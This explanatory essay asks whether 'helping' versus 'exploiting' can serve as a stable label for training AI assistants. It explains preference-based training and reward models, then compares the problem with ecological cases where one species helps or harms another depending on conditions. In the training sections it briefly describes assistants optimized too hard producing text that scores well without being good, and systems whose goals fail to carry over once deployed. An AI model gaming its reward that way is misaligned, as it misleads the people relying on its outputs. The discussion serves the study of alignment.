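# Can "helping" versus "exploiting" be a stable training label when the same interaction changes with context?

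## Training labels, and what it would mean for one to be stable

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on judgements about their behaviour. People, or other AI models, read what an assistant wrote and record whether it was good, or better than another response. The company then adjusts the assistant to produce more of what the judges approved. A company might also want judges to record whether the assistant helped or exploited the person using it. Ecologists sort relationships between species in a similar way, and they have found that two species can benefit each other in one environment while one harms the other in a different one. If relationships between people and AI systems also work like that, it is not obvious that anyone can label them as "helping" or "exploiting".

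Suppose a user asks an assistant for a thousand-word essay on the causes of the First World War and gets a good one. If she needs the text for a museum website she runs, the assistant has saved her an afternoon. If the user is instead a sixteen-year-old whose teacher set the essay so that he would practise building an argument, he misses that practice, and if he does this all year he ends it a worse writer than he would otherwise have been. The requests and the essays could be word-for-word the same in both cases.

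Students do use assistants this way. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of students writing essays with ChatGPT, includes one who copied most of the assignment into the chatbot and later pasted the finished essay into the editor without further edits. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offers a study mode for people in the schoolboy's position that guides them through a problem step by step instead of simply giving them an answer (*Introducing study mode*, 2025).

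### From a judgement to a trained model

A *training label* is a judgement attached to an example, and a developer trains a model to reproduce that judgement or act on it. The label can be a category ("helping"), a score (four out of five) or a preference between two responses. Modern assistants learn mostly from preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which was used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to follow instructions.

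The researchers hired about 40 contractors, collected demonstrations of the desired behaviour for about 13,000 prompts, and trained the model to imitate them. For the essay request, a demonstration might be a finished essay or a few questions to get the writer started. The model learns to produce whichever kind of response the contractor wrote.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses breaks down into 36 *preference pairs*, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Developers like pairs because most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a real example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Someone had asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril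 Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since political positions change. The person chose the longer answer. Even this label depends on when the question was asked, because the short answer was correct until February 2018.

The developer uses the pairs to train a *reward model*, a model that scores responses. It is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the score. The standard assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a judge choosing $y_c$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

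$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring one about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of each choice's probability. If the finished essay leads by 2 and the judge chose it, the penalty is about 0.13. If another judge chose the guiding questions for the same prompt, the penalty on that example is about 2.13, and training on it reduces the essay's lead.

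The last step is reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and score. The assistant writes responses to fresh prompts (31,000 of them in the original work, with no human labels at all), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the assistant's probabilities over responses, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for those of the version trained only to imitate. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is imperfect, and training an assistant too hard to raise its scores produces text that scores well without being good.

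Two features of this training process matter for "helping" and "exploiting". First, the reward model receives only a prompt and a response. A contractor who reads "write me an essay" has to imagine who is asking, and nobody records whom the contractor imagined. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this sort of missing information hidden context. Second, the result depends on who does the labelling. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

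The other is that the scores have no zero. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the predicted choices the same. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer in a pair is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. Suppose the schoolboy's pair consists of a finished essay, and a finished essay with tips for hiding its origin from the teacher. A sensible judge picks the plain essay. The data now record it as "chosen", though both responses leave him worse off than no response would. So preference pairs can rank responses without marking the point where help turns into harm. Getting that point into the data requires asking judges for a category, or including "do nothing" among the options.

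In Lambert's account, learning from human preferences has become one stage among several since 2022. In some of the others, a program checks the answer, which works for a sum but not for judging whether an essay helped its reader. AI models also supply many of the judgements. A developer may give a model a written principle and ask which of two responses fits it better, or have a model grade a response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria drawn up for that prompt. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, and AI labels are the reverse. It isn't clear that AI labels are an improvement for the essay. Forty contractors may imagine quite different users, but their disagreement at least shows up in the data. If an AI judge treats every user as the museum writer, its labels will be consistent but wrong for every schoolboy.

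### How ecologists label interactions

Ecologists name an interaction by its effect on each party. Pringle (2016), in *Orienting the Interaction Compass*, arranges the names by sign, with plus for a benefit, minus for a harm, and zero for no effect. The effect is on an individual's fitness (roughly, its success in surviving and reproducing) or a population's growth rate.

| Interaction | Effect on one party | Effect on the other |
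|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | + | + |
| Commensalism | + | 0 |
| Parasitism | + | − |
| Competition | − | − |
| Neutralism | 0 | 0 |

In a *mutualism*, both species do better than they would without each other. In a *parasitism*, one gains and the other does worse than it would alone. In a *commensalism*, one gains and the other is unaffected. These gains and losses are net effects. For example, many grasses feed carbon to fungi on their roots and get soil nutrients in return, but that trade is a mutualism only if the nutrients are worth more to the grass than the carbon it gives up.

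Ecologists use the term *context dependence* when the consequences of an interaction vary with place and time. If the interaction changes from a net benefit to a net harm, or the reverse, it has undergone a *sign change*.

The essay case fits the table if one column is for the company that sells the assistant and the other is for the user. The company earns its subscription fee either way, so its sign is always plus. The user's sign is plus for the museum writer, minus for the schoolboy, and zero for someone who would have written an equally good essay just as quickly without the assistant and learned nothing from doing so. The fit is loose because ecologists agree on fitness as their measure, even if they have to estimate it from things like growth and survival, and nobody has an equivalent measure for a person's interests. Ecologists also use "exploitation" to mean benefiting from an interaction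 that harms the partner, whereas moral philosophers use it to mean taking unfair advantage of someone, who may still be better off overall.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Someone who asks whether "helping" is a stable label could be asking about any of these:

1. *A fixed label.* The same act gets the same label in every context.
2. *A fixed rule.* One rule assigns the right label in every context, though the label itself varies.
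3. *Stable behaviour.* A model trained on the labels goes on behaving well in contexts it was not trained on.

Here $a$ is the act, $c$ is the context (everything apart from the act that affects whether it benefits or harms someone) and $y$ is the label. A fixed label means that $y = f(a)$, so the label depends only on the act. A fixed rule means that $y = f(a, c)$, so the label also depends on the context. Stable behaviour is a property of what a particular model learned from a finite set of examples, not of $f$.

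In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) apply a distinction from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen to training data. Sen called a value judgement "basic" if the person making it means it to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. A fixed label has to be basic. Pitis and colleagues suspect that most of the comparisons developers ask for are non-basic, since the better answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether a doctor is asking. They built a dataset in which every preference reverses under some alternative context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay with nutritional facts is better in one context, and an essay about the food industry is better in another. A preference can reverse in this way without either response changing from beneficial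 to harmful, since either essay might do its reader some good.

Losing the fixed label need not be a serious problem. A dose of medicine can be right for an adult and dangerous for a child, but "safe dose" still makes sense because the rule takes body weight as an input. A rule for essays could likewise take the user's purpose as an input. Study mode does this crudely, since switching it on tells the system something that the request leaves out. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* explains that the setting worked at launch through written instructions to the model, with plans to train the behaviour in later.

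But a fixed rule is easy to find if the context may contain anything. Pitis and colleagues note the extreme case, where the "context" is a sentence naming the preferred response. Predicting the preference is then trivial, and all the difficulty lies in working out the context. So a claim to have a fixed rule is interesting only if someone can state the context without including the verdict, and if the judge can know that context when labelling. The second condition is hard to meet in the schoolboy's case, because his loss builds up over a school year and the judge sees only one essay.

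Stable behaviour brings in *distributional shift*, a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and those it is used in. The worry is an old one in AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does badly on noisy ones and is often confident in its mistakes. *AI Alignment* (2023) extends the point to goals: a system that does what people intend on its training data may stop doing so once it is in use. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define the shift as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$:

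$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x, y)$$

The essay example shows two ways this can happen. Suppose the input states who the user is, and the training data contain few students. When schools adopt the assistant, the mix of inputs changes but the right label for each input does not. There is still a consistent rule to learn, but the model has seen too few examples of how it applies to students. Now suppose the input is only the request. Say that 80 in every 100 people who sent it during training needed only the text, and that the figure falls to 20 after schools adopt the assistant. The request is the same, but "helping" is now the wrong label for most of the people sending it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that familiar-looking inputs do not guarantee familiar conditions. It adds that a difference in distribution does not necessarily make a model fail. Whether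 it does depends on what changed and how robust the model is.

None of the three kinds of stability guarantees another. "Helping" might have a good rule that a model fails to learn because the harmful cases in its training data all happened to mention homework, and it learned to rely on that word instead. Conversely, an assistant that asks what an essay is for before writing it could behave well in many new contexts, even though nobody has a rule for the hard cases.

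The ecological evidence bears directly only on the fixed label. If two species do the same thing to each other in two environments, and the net effect is a benefit in one and a harm in the other, then no label attached to the act alone can be right in both. The evidence doesn't settle whether some rule could cover both environments, and even a rule that worked for fitness would not establish what counts as a benefit to a person, or compared with what. Nor does it show whether a model trained on such labels would behave stably, because yeast and root fungi do not learn from labels. Testing that requires training a model on them and observing its behaviour in contexts that were not in its training data.

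## Experiments and field studies in which one pair of species both helps and harms

To show that a fixed label fails, a study has to keep the same pair of species, change only their surroundings, and measure how each species does with and without its partner. *Context-dependent outcomes of mutualistic interactions* (Hoeksema and Bruna, 2015) defines context dependence along these lines. A plant that does well with one fungus and badly with another would not count, because the partner changed rather than the context.

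The same pair of species can switch between helping and harming in two ways. In a *changed effect*, a partner does exactly what it did before, but in a place where that does harm. In *changed behaviour*, the partner does something different, as when a cleaner fish stops picking parasites off another fish and bites its skin instead. Only a changed effect rules out a fixed label. Changed behaviour is much less of a problem, since a judge could call picking "helping" and biting "exploiting" on every reef.

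### Two yeast strains that feed each other

The clearest case of a changed effect comes from a laboratory experiment with two engineered strains of baker's yeast, reported in *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding Mutualism* (Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues, 2016). One strain, Trp⁻, cannot make the amino acid tryptophan, and the other, Leu⁻, cannot make leucine. Each overproduces the amino acid its partner lacks and leaks some into the surrounding liquid.

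The researchers grew each strain alone (a monoculture) and the two together (a co-culture), starting from the same total density. Every day they diluted each culture tenfold into fresh medium, so a population had to double about 3.3 times a day to maintain its numbers. In the main comparison they varied only the amount of tryptophan and leucine in the fresh medium, keeping them in a ratio of one to eight, roughly the ratio inside a yeast cell.

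| Tryptophan and leucine supplied (micromolar) | Trp⁻ with its partner | Leu⁻ with its partner | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8 | survives, but dies out alone | survives, but dies out alone | obligatory mutualism |
| 8 and 64 | more abundant than alone | more abundant than alone | facultative mutualism |
| 32 and 256 | less abundant than alone | about the same as alone | amensalism |

A mutualism is obligatory if neither partner can live without the other, and facultative if both can but do better together. In an amensalism, one partner is harmed and the other is unaffected. The Leu⁻ strain, which cannot make leucine, keeps the Trp⁻ strain, which cannot make tryptophan, alive in nutrient-poor medium but holds its numbers down in rich medium.

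Hoek and colleagues then tested 16 supply levels, from no added amino acids up to 200 micromolar tryptophan and 1,600 micromolar leucine. They started cultures from six mixtures of the strains and ran them for seven days. With nothing added, both strains died out. As the supply rose, the pair passed through obligatory mutualism, a narrow band in which only one strain could live alone, facultative mutualism, parasitism (Leu⁻ gained and Trp⁻ lost), competition (both lost), and a state in which one strain drove the other out. That makes seven regimes, as in the paper's text, though a figure caption gives eight. For cultures that had not settled after seven days, the researchers estimated the final numbers from how fast each strain was still growing.

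Hoek and colleagues compared final population sizes because division rates, which biologists often use to compare microbes, would not have revealed help or harm between surviving strains. Once a culture has settled, every surviving strain divides 3.3 times a day to keep up with the dilution, whether the other strain helps or harms it.

### Why the sign changes

A model with two equations reproduces the sequence. Let $X$ be the abundance of Trp⁻ and $Y$ that of Leu⁻, scaled so that the medium has room for a total of 1:

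$$\frac{dX}{dt} = r_x X\,\frac{Y+a}{Y+a+\kappa}\,(1-X-Y) - \delta X$$

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = r_y Y\,\frac{\beta X+a}{\beta X+a+\kappa}\,(1-X-Y) - \delta Y$$

A single number, $a$, represents both supplied amino acids because they always come in the same ratio. The fraction in each equation is the feeding term, which rises towards 1 as a strain gets more of what it needs, whether from the medium or from its partner. The constant $\kappa = 0.12$ sets how quickly this term levels off. The bracket $(1-X-Y)$ is the room left, which both strains use up. Dilution removes cells at a rate $\delta = 0.5$. In the model, Leu⁻ grows slightly more slowly than Trp⁻ ($r_y = 0.925$ against $r_x = 1$), and Trp⁻ contributes more to the exchange ($\beta = 2$).

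It is easy to work out when Trp⁻ can survive alone. Set $Y = 0$ and suppose that $X$ is very small, so that there is plenty of room. The population grows if its growth rate exceeds the death rate:

$$\frac{a}{a+0.12} > 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a > 0.12$$

The same calculation for Leu⁻ gives a threshold of about 0.14. Below 0.12 each strain needs the other, and between the two thresholds only Leu⁻ does. Solving the equations for the abundances at which both strains stop changing gives the rest of the sequence:

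| Supply $a$ | Trp⁻ alone | Trp⁻ with partner | Leu⁻ alone | Leu⁻ with partner | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | collapse |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.15 | obligatory mutualism |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.17 | facultative mutualism |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.17 | parasitism |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.16 | competition |
| 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0 | exclusion of Leu⁻ |

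At every supply level, Leu⁻ both feeds Trp⁻ and takes up room that Trp⁻ could have used. Suppose a few Trp⁻ cells are placed among Leu⁻ cells whose abundance is 0.2. Crowding always cuts the Trp⁻ cells' growth by a fifth. When $a = 0.1$, the leaked tryptophan raises the feeding term from 0.45 to 0.71, so even after crowding their growth rate rises from 0.45 to 0.57. This exceeds the death rate of 0.5, so the cells survive. When $a = 0.9$, they already have nearly all the tryptophan they can use. The leak raises the feeding term only from 0.88 to 0.90, and crowding lowers their growth rate to 0.72. The same equations apply in both media, but the classification changes from helping to harming because the leaked tryptophan adds less growth when the medium already supplies plenty.

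Hoek and colleagues counted cells but did not measure how much each cell leaked, so the constant leak is an assumption of the model. They also chose $\beta = 2$ partly because Leu⁻ had dominated their early co-cultures. At high supply, Leu⁻ alone was more abundant than Trp⁻ alone, although the model predicted the opposite. Still, the model predicted the order of the regimes before the researchers ran the full series, and that order holds in the model over a wide range of death rates.

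The two strains also compete unusually strongly, because they are almost genetically identical and need the same things from the medium. When the researchers made the strains' needs less similar in the model, mutualism covered more of the range and some of the other regimes disappeared. A bee and a flower don't compete for the same sugar, so there is no reason to expect them to pass through all seven regimes.

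For these yeast, the right label for leaking changes with the amino acid supply, but a fixed rule can determine it from that supply alone. A biologist could write that rule only after growing each strain alone at each supply level, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

Watching a co-culture for several days may give a rough estimate of the kind of interaction without the monocultures. Hoek and colleagues started 48 co-cultures in each of three media, with very different total numbers and mixtures of the strains. In the poorest medium, the strains quickly reached a ratio of one to one, while the total rose slowly. In the richest, the total settled quickly, but the ratio was still drifting after five days. A single cell count would therefore not be enough to identify the interaction. Starting numbers also mattered in the poorest medium, where cultures that began too small or too lopsided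 died out, although larger ones with the same food survived.

One microbe's effect on another can change between help and harm even when only one of them feeds the other. In *Modeling microbial cross-feeding at intermediate scale portrays community dynamics and species coexistence*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to published data on two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One strain feeds on glucose and releases acetate as waste, and the other can live on acetate. Acetate speeds the second strain's growth at low concentrations, but at high concentrations it is toxic to both strains, especially the one that eats it. Whether the first strain's waste helps or harms the second therefore depends on how much has built up.

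### Amoebae that pack food for the journey

In the yeast experiment, the supply was already in the medium when the strains began to leak. For the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, whether a bacterial partner helps or harms depends on conditions the amoeba meets later, when its spores land. The amoebae eat bacteria, and when food runs out, they gather into a fruiting body that sends spores to new patches of soil. Some amoebae carry *Paraburkholderia*, bacteria that they mostly cannot digest, and these infected amoebae can pack live food bacteria in with their spores. The packed food lets the spores grow where there is nothing else to eat. They don't need it where food is plentiful, and several studies have found that infected amoebae then produce fewer spores than uninfected ones.

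Scott, Queller and Strassmann (2022) tested both situations in one experiment, reported in *Context dependence in the symbiosis between Dictyostelium discoideum and Paraburkholderia*. They used four amoeba clones without the symbiont and eight with it, four for each of two *Paraburkholderia* species. To make infection levels comparable, they cured the infected clones with antibiotics and reinfected them. They put spores on plates with or without added food bacteria and counted the new spores after six days.

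On the plates without food, infected amoebae grew and uninfected ones could not. On the plates with food, the researchers expected to find the harm that earlier studies had reported, but they found none to either species. They think this is because they infected the amoebae with a smaller dose of bacteria, so dose may matter as much as food. The experiment therefore confirms the benefit without food, but the evidence for harm with food, and so for a switch from benefit to harm, comes from the earlier studies.

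Scott and colleagues also found that plates with more symbionts had fewer amoeba spores. This relationship appeared about a fifth as steep where food was scarce, but the difference is uncertain because the standard error of the estimate was nearly as large as the estimate itself. Food also affected the symbionts. One species was about five times as dense on plates without added food, where it had fewer competitors. The host therefore meets the same partner in different amounts as food changes, which makes this case harder to interpret than the yeast.

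An amoeba's descendants will land in both food-rich and food-poor patches, so the researchers also tested whether infection helps over many generations. They used the spore counts from the experiment to simulate 100 rounds of growth and dispersal across 100 patches. They compared lineages by the geometric mean of their output, because numbers multiply from round to round and one disastrous round can undo several good ones. When infection did no harm in rich patches, infected amoebae always did better. When the researchers added harm similar to that seen in the earlier studies, infected amoebae did better where food was usually scarce, and uninfected ones did better where it was usually plentiful. About a quarter of wild clones carry the symbiont, which suggests that soil is not consistently rich or poor in food.

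A label like "helping" could reasonably describe the bacteria's effect on a particular host spore or on the host lineage. The effect on a spore depends on the patch it is in, while the effect on the lineage depends on how common each kind of patch is. If the soil's mix of patches changed, the effect on the lineage would change too, even if each kind of patch had the same effect as before.

Other species can also affect whether an interaction helps or harms. Scott and colleagues describe earlier work on *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that keeps algae inside it. The host benefits from its algae in the light but is worse off with them in the dark. The algae seemed to be exploited, because they did worse with the host than on their own. But when another experiment added a competing alga to the water, the host ate the competitor, and its own algae were better off inside.

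### Bodyguards without an enemy

Aphids can inherit a bacterium, *Hamiltonella defensa*, that protects them from parasitoid wasps, whose larvae grow inside living aphids and kill them. *Similar cost of Hamiltonella defensa in experimental and natural aphid‐endosymbiont associations* summarizes experiments in which researchers put 11 varieties of the bacterium into two clones of black bean aphid that did not naturally carry it. The bacteria protected the aphids from wasps, but when there were no wasps, carriers died sooner and had fewer offspring. The bacterium may harm aphids by using up their food, setting off their immune systems, or poisoning them with toxins that act against wasps.

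The context here mostly changes the interaction's effect. Carrying the bacterium harms the aphid whether or not a wasp turns up. *Comparing constitutive and induced costs of symbiont-conferred resistance to parasitoids in aphids* separates this constant harm from the harm of fighting off an attack. Oddly, it reports that protected aphids that had survived an attack lived longer and reproduced more. One explanation, which the researchers call entirely speculative, is that the wasp injects something that kills some of the bacteria, which would reduce the harm of carrying them. If so, the attack changes the symbiont as well as the value of its protection.

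A protective bacterium can become rarer in an aphid population even when an enemy it protects against is present. *Parasitoid species diversity has no effect on protective symbiont diversity* tracked whole aphid populations with different wasp species. The bacterium became rarer without wasps and also when the only wasp was *Aphidius colemani*, even though both varieties of the bacterium in the experiment protect aphids against that species. Only *Lysiphlebus fabarum*, the most common wasp on these aphids in the wild, made carriers more common, and only carriers of one of the two varieties. A test that exposed single aphids to *A. colemani* and counted survivors would have supported the label "helping", even though carriers were becoming rarer in the population.

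A rule for this case would therefore need to account for which wasp is present, and the label can differ between varieties of the same bacterium. *Emergent symbiont strains provide thermally robust protection against co-evolved and novel parasitoids* describes a variety in pea aphids that raised the aphids' odds of surviving one wasp species by 80% but did not protect them against another.

The timing of attacks matters too, even if their average frequency doesn't change. In a short model that appears in Hoeksema and Bruna's chapter, the biologist John Jaenike supposes that a parasite kills or sterilizes every host it infects unless the host carries a protective symbiont, and that 3% of a carrier's offspring fail to inherit the symbiont. If the parasite infects 5% of hosts in every generation, the share of carriers settles at the point where losses by failed inheritance equal gains by protection:

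$$0.05\,(1-q) = 0.03 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = 0.4$$

If the parasite instead infects every host once in 20 generations, the average infection rate is still 5%, but only carriers come through each epidemic. Their share jumps to nearly 100%, then falls by 3% of its value each generation until the next epidemic, averaging roughly three-quarters. In this model, carrying the symbiont does not reduce the host's fitness. If it does, as in aphids, a biologist who visits between epidemics will find most hosts carrying a symbiont that harms them and gives them no benefit at the time. Jaenike points out that such long gaps between epidemics could make it hard to identify what keeps the symbiont common.

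### Cleaner fish that bite

On coral reefs, small cleaner fish eat parasites off the skin of larger "clients". They also sometimes bite off mucus and scales, which ecologists call cheating. Hoeksema and Bruna report a 2005 field study by Cheney and Côté, which found that cleaning gobies cheated less in places where clients carried more parasites.

Here the cleaner's behaviour changes with the context. The effect of honest cleaning probably changes too, since removing parasites does little good for a client that has hardly any. But the study is observational, and Hoeksema and Bruna warn that such correlations can come from unmeasured differences between sites. For instance, a reef with many parasites may also have more clients to choose from, which could affect how a cleaner treats each one.

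Dunkley, Ward and colleagues (2020), in *To clean or not to clean*, studied another species, the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, in a lagoon on the Great Barrier Reef. Low tide cuts the lagoon off from the sea for half of each tidal cycle, so client fish and their parasites cannot move in and out freely, and the researchers expected food for cleaners to be less reliable there. Three snorkellers made 179 observations of up to 20 minutes each, almost 53 hours in all, and saw 2,803 cleaning interactions. They recorded a bite whenever the client jolted.

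This wrasse normally waits at a fixed "cleaning station" and lives on what it gets from clients, but adults in this study spent more than half their time wandering the reef, and did more of their cleaning while wandering than at their stations. In 43% of observations the cleaners pecked at a coral, possibly for food. Juveniles were more likely than adults to bite clients, the reverse of the usual pattern. Late in the day, bites were more likely at low tide, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left differences between observers out of the analysis.

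Dunkley and colleagues suggest that the mutualism may be breaking down and shifting towards parasitism. This fits with *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales*, a review that places cleaning on a continuum between mutualism and parasitism and attributes the differences to the environment, the partners' behaviour and individual decisions. However, the study covered only one lagoon, and its comparison with normal behaviour relies on other teams' studies of other reefs. The tidal explanation is also incomplete, because many of the regular clients were resident fish that Dunkley's team would not expect to leave with the tide.

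The study also does not show how cleaning affected the clients overall. The researchers recorded what the cleaners did, but did not count the clients' parasites or track the clients' growth or survival. A client that loses a mouthful of mucus and a dozen parasites may still be better off than one that was not cleaned. Labelling each bite "exploiting" and each parasite removed "helping" would describe the cleaner's behaviour accurately, but would not show whether the whole visit helped or harmed the client.

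## Reviews of how often interactions change sign, and what stays constant

The yeast strains show that a partner's effect can change sign, but they don't show how often this happens across species. If the interactions between nearly all pairs of species kept the same sign everywhere, a judge could use fixed labels and accept a few mistakes.

*How context dependent are species interactions?* (Chamberlain, Bronstein and Rudgers, 2014) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of earlier studies. It covered 247 published articles on mutualism, competition and predation. Hoeksema and Bruna explain that it used studies in which the context varied within the study. The team recorded whether the effect of an interaction changed sign between contexts, and calculated the effect's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean.

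These two measures can rank interactions differently. Suppose a fungus adds 1, 1 and 10 grams to a plant's weight in three soils. The effect's coefficient of variation is 1.3, but its sign never changes. Another fungus adds 5 grams in two soils and reduces the plant's weight by 1 gram in the third. Its coefficient is lower, about 1.15, but a fixed label of "helping" would be wrong in the third soil.

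Mutualism, competition and predation varied about equally in magnitude. Mutualism was the most likely to change sign and predation the least, though mutualism did not differ strongly from competition. Both sign and magnitude varied most between places and along gradients of physical conditions, and least with the presence or absence of a third species. But this pattern was not consistent across the three kinds of interaction. Laboratory studies had the most variable outcomes.

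These results don't measure the share of interactions in nature that change sign. Researchers tend to vary conditions they expect to matter, and in a laboratory they can push those conditions to extremes, as Hoek's team did with the yeast. The ranking of mutualism above predation is probably more trustworthy than any overall frequency. Chamberlain's *Conditionality data* (2014) is a starting point for checking this ranking, and contains the data but not the code for the final analyses.

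### What predicts whether root fungi help a plant

Ecologists have run thousands of experiments on mycorrhizas, partnerships in which plants trade carbon for nutrients from fungi in their roots. In a typical experiment, they add fungi to some seedlings and not to others, then compare how the two groups grow.

Karst, Marczak and colleagues (2008), in *The Mutualism–Parasitism Continuum in Ectomycorrhizas*, combined studies of the fungi that sheathe the roots of many trees. On average, seedlings with fungi grew heavier, whichever fungus they had. The gain differed between groups of host plants, but adding phosphorus did not change it. Karst and colleagues warn that publication bias and problems of method distort the range of results. If researchers are less likely to publish experiments in which the fungi had no effect or did harm, the average will overstate the benefit.

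*Context-dependency in plant response to mycorrhizal fungi* (Hoeksema, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2009), a larger analysis of more than 700 experiments, tested many possible explanations together and did find that the surroundings mattered. Plants gained much more from the fungi when the soil contained a more complex community of microbes. The type of plant also mattered, but whether the experiment was in a laboratory or a field had little effect on the average response. Hoeksema and Bruna describe a later analysis of 306 laboratory studies, in which the benefit was more than twice as large when other soil microbes were present as when the background soil was sterile. Added fertilizer mattered much less.

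Fertilizer may be a poor predictor because its effect depends on which nutrient the plant lacks. In a model by the ecologist Nancy Johnson, plants need nitrogen to capture the carbon they trade, and the fungi supply phosphorus, so the trade is worth most where nitrogen is plentiful and phosphorus is scarce. Experiments tend to support this. Adding nitrogen to phosphorus-poor soil makes the fungi more helpful, while adding it to phosphorus-rich soil can make them harmful. An analysis of 130 studies also found larger benefits where phosphorus limited plants more than nitrogen did. A rule for labelling these fungi would therefore need both nutrients as inputs.

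These positive averages don't rule out frequent harm. A fungus that increases a plant's mass by 3 grams in eight soils and reduces it by 2 grams in two others has an average effect of plus 2 grams. Hoeksema and Bruna point out that ecologists have to look at the variation around an average to learn about context dependence. They also caution that comparisons between separate studies are correlational, because conditions were not randomly assigned to the studies.

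### Differences that only look like context dependence

Some apparent sign changes come from how researchers study an interaction. *Addressing context dependence in ecology* (Catford, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) calls context dependence "mechanistic" if one factor really alters the effect of another, and "apparent" if it comes from confounding factors, problems of statistical inference or differences in method.

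The cleaner fish results may be confounded, because reefs with more parasites may differ in other ways too. Even if a fungus helps plants slightly everywhere, some small experiments will find harm by chance. Differences in method can also mislead. If one team tests a fungus in sterile soil and another tests a different fungus in living soil, a reader may attribute a difference in results to the fungi when it came from the soil.

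Yet the effect of sterile soil may also be partly real. Hoeksema and Bruna describe a meta-analysis of 160 studies that found plants gained more from their mutualists when enemies were present, apparently because root microbes often protect plants from disease. Plants in sterile soil face fewer diseases, so they may gain less from that protection. Training labels raise a similar difficulty, because two judges who label the same essay differently may have imagined different users, or imagined the same user but applied different standards.

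The scale of measurement can also create or hide context dependence. Spake, Bowler and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding 'it depends' in ecology*, distinguish additive scales, such as grams gained, from multiplicative ones, such as percentage growth. Here are some invented weights for a plant in three soils:

| Soil | Without fungus | With fungus | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2 g | 4 g | +2 g | 2.0 |
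| Rich | 10 g | 14 g | +4 g | 1.4 |
| Very rich | 20 g | 18 g | −2 g | 0.9 |

Between the poor and rich soils, the benefit doubles in grams but shrinks as a ratio, so an ecologist could report either that richer soil strengthens the mutualism or that it weakens it. In the very rich soil, the fungus does harm on both scales. Spake and colleagues explain that a smooth transformation cannot remove a true sign change if it preserves the order of the measurements. For example, 18 is less than 20, and the logarithm of 18 is also less than the logarithm of 20. Their real example is bamboo in Japan, where denser forest canopy makes invasion less likely in warm regions and more likely in cool ones under any such rescaling of the probability.

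An average over several contexts does not have this protection. Suppose a plant weighs 10 grams in each of two soils without a fungus. With the fungus, it weighs 16 grams in one soil and 5 in the other. The ordinary average rises from 10 to 10.5, but the geometric mean, which Scott's team used for amoeba lineages, falls to about 8.9. A farmer who harvests both fields gains from the fungus, but a lineage that grows in one soil after the other loses. So even when people agree on every measurement, whether an interaction "helps on average" can depend on which average they use.

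### Do mutualisms turn into parasitisms in nature?

*Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown* (Frederickson, 2017) argues that experiments can turn mutualisms into parasitism, but that this rarely happens in nature. Field evidence partly supports this. *Towards a Probabilistic Understanding About the Context-Dependency of Species Interactions* (Song, Von Ahn and colleagues) reports that experiments more often find mutualisms becoming antagonistic than the reverse, whereas field observations find more switches from antagonism to mutualism.

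Six and Klepzig (2021) give several reasons why sign changes might be rare in *Context Dependency in Bark Beetle-Fungus Mutualisms Revisited*. Some partners cannot live without each other. For example, one stinkbug needs a bacterium to reach adulthood, so a switch to harm would kill both. In other mutualisms, each partner benefits from something the other does anyway at no extra cost, so a change in conditions is less likely to make the interaction harmful. Partnerships that do become harmful may dissolve or die out too quickly for ecologists to see them often.

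Six and Klepzig reviewed the fungi that live with bark beetles in conifers and found evidence that the benefits of these mutualisms varied in size, but none that they changed sign. They also cite a meta-analysis in which ants that defend plants routinely had a positive effect on the plants and only occasionally a neutral one. Ants that farm fungus have evolved with their crop for tens of millions of years, and *A new conceptual framework for host-microbe symbiosis* (Khadempour, 2026) describes the relationship as always a mutualism.

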